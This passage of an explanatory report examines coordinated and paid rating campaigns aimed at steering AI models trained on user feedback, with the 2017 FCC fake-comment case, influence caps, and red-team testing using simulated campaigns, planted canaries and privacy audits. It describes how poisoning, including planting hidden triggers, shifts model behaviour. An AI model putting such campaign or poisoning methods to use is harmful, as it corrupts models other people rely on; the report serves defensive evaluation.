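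When members of a group all follow its decision, their ratings can overstate how much they agree. If a union's 1,000 members split 510 to 490 and then all submit the majority's rating, that rating leads by 1,000, although the members' own opinions would have given it a lead of only 20. Penrose's rule, which weights a group by the square root of its size, is therefore a better fit for this union than for a community whose members each hold the view themselves.

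The principle of equal weight also counts against paid campaigns. If a company hires 2,000 people to submit its preferred rating, the company's preference counts 2,000 times and everyone else's influence shrinks. People with no organizer and no budget lose the most. Refusing to count paid ratings can therefore protect equality between people.

A thumbs-up doesn't show whether a user thought an answer was accurate or just liked it. Developers could ask about accuracy and preference separately, then give correlated ratings less weight only when they measure accuracy.

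### Coordination as leverage

Research on algorithmic collective action starts from the perspective of people who are affected by a model but have no say in its design. A job applicant can't choose the training data for a skill-profiling system and, acting alone, has almost no effect on the system. Applicants who coordinate can change its behaviour without waiting for the firm to act. Solanki and colleagues describe this as a possible "response from below". Earlier work in the same tradition covers data strikes, in which users withhold data to put pressure on a company.

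A cap on users' influence leaves the developer free to choose the data, the training objective and the cap itself. If the developer's interests conflict with those of its users, giving less weight to coordinated input strengthens the developer, which already had more power.

Privacy measures can have this effect even when the firm adopts them for good reasons, because they raise the number of members a group needs. Solanki and colleagues warn that a firm could also use privacy as a pretext. They note that employers can cite privacy law to withhold workplace data from worker representatives in collective bargaining. They found no specific evidence that any platform had used privacy to block algorithmic collective action.

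The leverage argument doesn't justify everything a group might do. Solanki and colleagues acknowledge that groups could misuse their influence or pursue conflicting goals. If applicants use a hidden tag to get credit for a skill they lack, honest applicants who don't know about the tag lose out. The case for tolerating coordination is much stronger when a group is correcting an error that harms its members, such as a system that overlooks skills they have.

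### A minority and a campaign with identical data

Suppose two platforms each have 100,000 contributors, who rate a response that explains a religious fast sympathetically. On one platform, 5,000 contributors belong to the religion and sincerely give the response the top rating of 1. On the other, an organizer secretly pays 5,000 real people to give it that rating. The other 95,000 ratings on each platform average 0. The two platforms' ratings, time stamps and account histories match exactly.

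A rule that uses only the submissions is a function f(X) of the dataset X. Both platforms have the same X, so they get the same result. If the rule involves chance, they get each possible result with the same probability. This holds for every such rule, including one an AI system applies after searching for subtle patterns.

| Weight given to each of the 5,000 | Mean rating with the minority | Mean rating with the campaign |
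|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 0.59 | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

A designer who wants to hold the campaign to a shift of 0.03 must hold the minority to the same shift.

In practice, campaigns and minorities will usually differ a little, and the size of the difference limits how well any detector can tell them apart. Let t be the largest gap, over all possible patterns in the data, between the chance that a campaign produces the pattern and the chance that a minority does. A detector's success rate on campaigns can exceed its false alarm rate on minorities by at most t. If t is 0.1, a detector that catches 90 percent of campaigns also flags at least 80 percent of minorities. A campaign can reduce t by copying how a real community rates, especially on a platform that publishes its ratings.

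When a covert campaign and a real minority produce identical data, how much weight to give the group depends on how common campaigns are and how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose one in five such groups is a campaign, and letting a campaign through does three times as much harm as silencing a minority. Counting everyone then has an expected harm of 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, while ignoring the group has an expected harm of 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, so counting everyone is better. Ignoring the group would be better only if letting a campaign through did more than four times as much harm as silencing a minority.

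To treat the two groups differently, the designer needs other evidence, such as payment records, instructions to recruits, or answers from account holders about whether they chose their own ratings.

### The 2017 net neutrality comments

US regulators faced this problem in 2017, when the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) was considering repealing its net neutrality rules. These rules barred internet providers from blocking or slowing websites, or charging companies for faster delivery. Federal agencies must let the public comment on proposed rules, and this proposal drew more than 22 million comments. According to *Information Security* (2020), a report from Congress's audit office (GAO), the surge of comments made the filing system unavailable in May 2017.

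The New York attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of the comments were fake (Arbel, 2021, *New York Attorney General*).

| Source of the fake comments | Number | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign funded by the broadband industry | more than 8.5 million | for repeal |
| One 19-year-old in California | more than 7.7 million | against repeal |
| Unidentified source | more than 1.6 million | against repeal |

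Only about four million comments were left, less than a fifth of the total. The industry group spent $4.2 million on its campaign, or about 50 cents per fake comment. Internal documents showed that it wanted to create the appearance of "widespread grassroots support" to give the FCC's chairman cover for repeal. It hired companies that copied names and addresses they already held and claimed that the people listed had agreed to take part. One company used information from a data breach.

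The Technology Policy Institute's *Public Comments in the World of Massively Multiplayer Regulatory Proceedings* (2017) identified some likely fake comments by searching for email domains associated with a fake-address generator. It also examined comments assembled from interchangeable phrases and pointed out that these weren't necessarily fraudulent. A real person might have chosen the phrases and signed the result. Investigators can't determine from the text alone whether that happened.

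In a letter about the proceeding, the FCC wrote that its order didn't rely on or cite comments that merely stated support or opposition. It had invited people who complained that false comments were submitted in their names to make a filing. In July 2018 its chairman proposed rebuilding the comment system with a CAPTCHA, according to the Benton Institute's *FCC Proposes Rebuilding Comment System After Millions Were Found Fake* (2018). Gizmodo objected that a CAPTCHA wouldn't stop a person from commenting under someone else's name. In 2021, three of the companies behind the fake comments agreed to pay $4.4 million in fines and change their practices. The attorney general found no evidence that the broadband companies had direct knowledge of the fraud and concluded that they hadn't broken New York law.

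The FCC could ignore bare statements of support because an agency is supposed to weigh arguments, and repeating an argument doesn't make it stronger. A shared model tuned on average ratings receives only the count, without the reasons behind it. Its developer could imitate the FCC by asking raters for reasons on contested topics and having reviewers consider each distinct reason once. This would protect against repetition but discard information about how many people care. A writer at the Center for Progressive Reform, a US research and advocacy group, argues that agencies should take mass expressions of public opinion more seriously.

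### Penalizing deception instead of agreement

One compromise is to give honest groups full weight and remove input that depends on deception. In *Adoption of Recommendations* (2021), the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, distinguishes between mass comments, computer-generated comments and comments that carry the name of someone who didn't submit them. It treats mass comments mainly as a processing problem and stresses that wide participation isn't objectionable in itself. For false attributions, it recommends letting people ask agencies to remove or anonymize comments made in their names. The recommendations aren't binding, and the Conference took no position on how much weight the number of comments should carry.

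For a shared model, deception would include submitting ratings from accounts without their owners' consent, using several accounts to pose as different people, and secretly paying for a particular rating. A public appeal from a union or church would not count as deception. Use of AI is a poor test of deception, because someone may honestly ask a chatbot to put their own opinion into words.

It is difficult to prove that a group is a covert campaign. Suppose 20 of 1,000 groups on a platform are covert campaigns, and a detector catches 90 percent of them while wrongly flagging 5 percent of honest groups. It flags 18 campaigns and 49 honest groups, so nearly three quarters of the groups it flags are honest. The philosopher David Estlund argues that people excluded from a decision are owed reasons that meet a high standard of proof. By that standard, a flag justifies an investigation and perhaps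 a delay, but removal should require evidence of deception and a chance to appeal.

### Labels that leave a group's weight unchanged

A milder response is to disclose coordination without changing how much coordinated input counts. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9643* (2026) takes this approach to public comments. It would require agencies to verify, as far as possible, that a human submitted each electronic comment, and to label comments that belong to an organized mass of identical or substantively identical submissions. The text describes mass comments as a vital part of rulemaking and provides that nothing in the act affects how agencies consider them.

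The House passed an earlier version in May 2024, according to the office of Congressman Clay Higgins, the bill's sponsor. On 22 July 2026, a committee voted 24 to 19 to send an amended bill to the full House (LegiScan, *Bill Texts*, 2026).

Keeping a rating's weight unchanged when a member declares a link to an organizer gives honest groups a reason to cooperate. If declaring the link cut the weight to a tenth, members who hid it would have ten times the influence of those who declared it. A platform that doesn't penalize disclosure can reserve its penalties for people who conceal payment or control.

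A label may still affect how people treat a comment. In 2021 the advocacy group Free Press argued that agencies must not treat comments from the public like fraudulent ones, and worried that the Conference's draft might denigrate mass comments as disruptive. Labels based on similar wording can also miss the worst offenders. Schneier on Security (2021) noted that the fake net neutrality comments were easy to detect because they were crude, and that AI could produce genuine-seeming comments at scale. A covert operator who has AI reword every comment might avoid a label that a church would get for openly sharing a form letter.

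### Giving a group a seat

A developer can also give an organized group a visible role instead of relying on its members' ratings to move an average. The Administrative Conference similarly encourages agencies to accept one comment with many signatures in place of many identical comments. On a platform, a patients' group might get one of 20 seats on a panel that reviews medical answers. It could explain its objections there, and everyone could see how much influence it had. Its members' ratings would still count on other topics, but the developer would have to decide whether to count them on medical answers too, since that would give members two ways to influence the same decision.

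This helps a small group whose members care intensely, because a good argument can persuade the rest of the panel even if the group could never win a vote. But somebody has to decide which groups get seats, and established organizations are more likely to get them than unorganized people. A group's leaders may also misrepresent its members. The developer would need to check each group's funding and membership, because covert operators could apply for a seat through a front organization, such as the Russian campaign's sham research centre. Fixed terms and a few seats for randomly chosen contributors would make the panel harder for any organized group to capture.

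## Testing a cap with simulated campaigns and stating what it guarantees

A proved limit on a mean rating doesn't show how far a campaign can change what the model tells people. To find out, an evaluator can run simulated campaigns against test copies of the model and compare the damage with the proved limits.

In the running example, the designer tolerates a shift of at most 0.03 in a mean rating. Suppose the designer has raised the cost of taking part to $22.50 per person, so the company can hire 888 recruits with its $20,000. Together with the 600 volunteers, they form a coalition of 1,488. The designer therefore sets k at 1,500, since a coalition of that size can shift the mean by exactly 0.03.

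### Running the campaigns

1. Fix the behaviour to protect and the change that would matter. Here the evaluator writes 200 questions to which the company's product and several rivals are equally good answers, and calls a model biased if it recommends the company's product more than half the time. Training involves chance, so suppose that even honest ratings produce a biased model 1 percent of the time. The designer will accept up to 5 percent.
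2. Choose a range of group sizes, from zero to well past k. The larger sizes show how close the cap is to failing.
3. Have people who know the system's rules plan several campaigns for each size.
4. For each size, replace the simulated members' honest ratings with planned ones and train many copies of the model with different random seeds. Include every filter and check that the real system uses.
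5. Plot the share of biased models against k, and draw the proved ceiling on the same chart.

The table shows invented results for a campaign that targets one response. The system adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to that response's mean rating, so the group privacy formula for Gaussian noise gives a ceiling for each retraining.

| Coalition size k | Largest shift in the mean, before noise | Proved ceiling on the chance of a biased model | Biased models in 285 runs |
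|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | (1% assumed) | 3 (1.1%) |
| 30 | 0.0006 | 4.2% | 3 (1.1%) |
| 100 | 0.002 | 37% | 4 (1.4%) |
| 500 | 0.01 | nearly 100% | 5 (1.8%) |
| 1,500 | 0.03 | nearly 100% | 7 (2.5%) |
| 3,000 | 0.06 | nearly 100% | 31 (10.9%) |

For a coalition of 500 people, the size that worries the designer, the ceiling no longer rules out any outcome, so the only evidence about the model's behaviour comes from the test runs.

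The chart should show the number of people in the coalition as well as their share. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that nearly the same number of altered examples could plant hidden triggers in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest models trained on 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. A mean rating, however, depends on the coalition's share, so an evaluator who expects the platform to grow needs both figures.

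### How many training runs a test needs

A standard formula, given in the medical guide *Statistical primer*, shows how many runs each group size needs. To detect a change in a rate from p₁ to p₂, with average p̄, the number is

[1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)².

The constants give a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real change.

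| Change in the rate of biased models | Runs for each group size |
|---|---|
| 1% to 2% | 2,319 |
| 1% to 5% | 285 |
| 1% to 10% | 100 |
| 1% to 20% | 40 |

Testing six group sizes, including zero, takes 1,710 runs, or 285 for each size. Each of the five nonzero sizes is compared with the honest runs, which creates five chances of a false alarm. Cutting each chance to 1 percent raises the requirement to 424 runs for each size.

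Failing to detect a rise doesn't show that the cap works, so the evaluator also has to estimate how high the true rate of biased models could be. In the invented results, seven biased models in 285 runs is not clearly different from three. The true rate is below about 4.6 percent with 95 percent confidence, which just meets the designer's limit. Fifty runs with no biased models would still leave a rate of 5.8 percent possible, and it takes 59 such runs to rule out 5 percent.

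Asking one model more questions can't replace training more models, because all its answers depend on the same training run. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that accuracy varied between runs of the same fine-tuning recipe, with a standard deviation of about 4.4 percentage points. With that much variation, reliably detecting even the study's largest effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 runs of each version.

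An evaluator can use fewer runs by comparing the average share of answers that favour the product. With the same spread, 26 runs for each group size would detect a four-point rise 90 percent of the time. But an average can hide an occasional badly biased model, so this test suits a designer who cares about general drift.

### Planted records and the privacy guarantee

In *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2020), Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea used small groups of planted records to test the privacy guarantee. They replaced k records in a dataset with copies of one planted record, then trained 500 models on the original data and 500 on the altered data. A detector guessed from each model whether its training data contained the planted records.

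Let p₁ be the rate at which the detector answers yes for altered data, and p₀ the rate for original data. If δ is zero, group privacy limits p₁/p₀ to e^(kε). The true ε must therefore be at least

ln(p₁/p₀)/k.

Suppose the detector flags 450 of the 500 models trained with four planted records, and 50 of the 500 trained without them. At 99 percent confidence, p₁ is at least about 86 percent and p₀ at most about 14 percent, so ε is at least 0.45. This would refute a developer's promise that ε is 0.1.

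The number of runs limits how large an ε such a test can show. With 500 runs of each kind, even a perfect detector can show a ratio of only about 94, which means an ε of 4.54 for one planted record, 0.57 for eight, and 0.003 for 1,500. Small planted groups are therefore better for catching a faulty proof or a software error, and large ones are better for measuring harm.

Jagielski and colleagues planted up to eight records. On shopping data with a proved ε of 4, their best test of a small neural network showed an ε of 0.46. Most of their results were within a factor of about 12 of the proved value. A gap like this can mean that the proof is loose and the training protects people better than the proved ε implies, or that the test is weak and a better attacker would have more effect.

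They had direct evidence of how weak a test can be. Using a standard planted pattern on pictures of clothing, they never measured an ε above 0.11, even when training had clipping but no noise and so no privacy guarantee. They then designed planted records to push the model in the direction in which ordinary data vary least, where even a clipped gradient stands out. With these records, no noise, and the same starting parameters in every run, the measured ε reached the maximum of 4.54.

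An evaluator can use the same check by running each simulated campaign against an uncapped copy of the system. If the campaign fails there too, its failure against the capped system is no evidence that the cap works.

Later audits came much closer to the proved values. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) reports measured values within about 30 percent of the proved ones in a broad range of settings, including some where the attacker sees only the final model. This suggests that weak tests caused much of the gap in 2020.

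But Modi and colleagues also built a version of private training that makes a low measured ε hard to interpret. It repeatedly drops the records that are most unusual under the current model. The proved ε stays the same, while the measured ε falls to nearly zero in many standard tests. They conclude that either the filtered training is more private than the proof shows or existing tests miss some of the privacy loss. A campaign whose ratings look ordinary might pass this filter.

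A measured effect above the ceiling usually points to a software error or a test of a change the guarantee doesn't cover. *Beyond Membership* (2025) reports tests that replaced a record and measured a higher ε than the guarantee for adding or removing one allows, but stayed within the separate guarantee for replacement. An evaluator who simulates existing contributors switching their ratings should therefore use a replacement guarantee.

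### When retraining costs too much

Few evaluators can train a large language model hundreds of times, but newer audits need only one training run. The evaluator prepares thousands of distinctive records, called canaries, and flips a coin for each to decide whether it goes into the training data. After training, the evaluator guesses which ones went in. If ε is 1 and δ is zero, no guessing method can average more than 73 percent correct, so a clearly better score refutes the guarantee.

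These audits have improved quickly. *UniAud* (2025), which covers image and language models, reports that earlier one-run tests without access to a model's internals measured an ε of about 1.3 when the proved value was 4. Its own method comes close to the 2.2 measured by tests with internal access, and saves at least 1,000 training runs. *Let's Ask Gauss* (Agrawal, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gets tighter results by keeping a numerical score for each canary instead of a yes-or-no guess. According to *Detectability without Interference* (2026), one-run audits are still weaker than audits that train the model repeatedly, partly because canaries interfere with one another.

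The choice of canary matters for language models. In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Google model with 12 billion parameters on emails from the energy company Enron. They planted 3,000 canaries and held back another 3,000 for comparison. The canaries were invented company emails written by a language model with its randomness turned up, which made them unusual but still learnable. In a smaller model trained with very little privacy noise, these canaries detected worrying memorization that no older type detected.

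Mitchell and colleagues also repeated each canary up to 30 times, which imitates a small group submitting the same text. But memorizing a text is different from acting on it, and thousands of small groups are not equivalent to one campaign of 1,500 people with a common aim. Mitchell and colleagues warn that a clean audit is necessary but often not enough to call a model private.

To measure behaviour with less compute, an evaluator can repeat only the training stage that uses contributors' ratings, starting each time from the same saved model. A smaller model can replace the full one in most tests. In those tests, the simulated campaign should keep its real number of members when it plants a rare claim, and its real share of the ratings when it tries to move an average. Testing only the honest data and the target size of 1,500 cuts the number of runs from 1,710 to 570. A few full-size runs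 can then reveal large differences between the small model and the full one, but they can't establish a rate of 5 percent.

### Errors that make a cap look stronger than it is

**Testing one attacker.** In the noisy rating example, the cap lets one person raise a 1 percent chance to at most 1.05 percent, but it lets 100 people raise it to 37 percent. Detecting the one-person effect would take more than half a million runs for each group size, so any test of practical size with one attacker will almost certainly miss it.

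**Counting accounts as people.** *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (2023) describes guarantees for Google's phone keyboard that cover each device, so they cover a person only if that person has one device. They also assume devices follow the training rules. In the running example, if recruits and volunteers averaged 1.2 accounts each, 1,500 people would have 1,800 accounts and could shift the mean by 0.036. An evaluator can pay testers to try to open second accounts and use their success rate to correct k.

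Tests should allow for groups that adapt, because a real campaign can watch what fails and change its plan. Modi and colleagues therefore designed some canaries to get past their own filter. An evaluator should let the simulated attackers study the cap and try several times, then measure their best plan in fresh runs. Measuring it in the runs used to choose it exaggerates its success, because some of that success was luck. *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* (2026) corrected a published audit for a similar error and got values of ε that were 13 to 34 percent smaller. *Canaries in the Bank* (2026), an audit that treats each user as one unit, avoids the problem by first choosing its attacks on public data.

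If the budget resets at each retraining, the total can keep growing. Tang, Korolova and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12*, found that Apple's software at the time allowed a total privacy loss (ε) of up to 16 a day across four kinds of data. The allowance renewed daily, so the total could reach 5,840 over a year.

The same error weakens an influence cap. If twelve monthly updates reuse the same ratings with fresh noise, the ceiling for 30 people rises from 4.2 percent to 40 percent for an outcome that depends on all twelve. Keeping it at 4.2 percent for the year takes about 3.5 times as much noise in each update. *Scalable and Private Federated Learning Using Distributed Differential Privacy and Secure Aggregation* (2026) describes the simplest remedy, setting a total ε and dividing it equally among the rounds.

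Limiting how often each person takes part also helps. In *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (2026), the privacy loss of Google's keyboard model depends on the maximum number of rounds one device may join and the minimum gap between them. A cap on ratings needs a similar rule. If people may rate the same response again each month and the platform keeps the old ratings, 1,500 campaigners can supply 18,000 ratings in a year.

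### A statement of guarantee

A useful guarantee defines exactly what it counts. VaultGemma's guarantee covers sequences of 1,024 tokens. Sinha, McKenna and their colleagues specify that repeated sequences count separately and that the training data could include the same document up to seven times, so readers can tell that the guarantee does not cover a whole document or its author.

A guarantee against campaigns must also name the group and explain how the platform knows the members are different people. The statement below is for the running example and uses invented test results.

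| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Protected behaviour | Recommending one company's product in more than half of 200 test questions that rival products answer equally well |
| Coalition size, k | 1,500 people, based on 888 paid recruits and 600 volunteers |
| Unit counted | One person, whose rating of a response counts once during the period |
| Identity check | One account per personhood credential, from a single issuer, with a monthly live check; in trial purchases, recruiting one participant cost at least $22.50 |
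| Period covered | The 2027 calendar year, with twelve monthly retrainings |
| Maximum change | A shift of 0.03 in a response's mean rating, before noise; at each retraining, a chance of a biased model below 5 percent, compared with about 1 percent on honest data |
| Evidence | Proof for the mean rating; for behaviour, seven biased models in 285 runs with 1,500 simulated campaigners, and no useful proved limit |
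| Not covered | Responses that fewer than 100,000 people have rated, people with several credentials, web articles used in training, and other behaviours |

The limit on biased models applies to each retraining separately. If the retrainings were independent, a 5 percent chance of a biased model every month would mean a 46 percent chance of at least one during the year. The developer should therefore test every new model on the 200 questions before releasing it.

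The statement also leaves a margin of only 12 people. If the price of a recruit fell to $15, the company could afford 1,333 recruits, who together with the volunteers could shift the mean by almost 0.039. The developer should repeat the trial purchases during the year and withdraw the statement if the price drops below $22.50. A change to the training method or the identity check would also require new tests.
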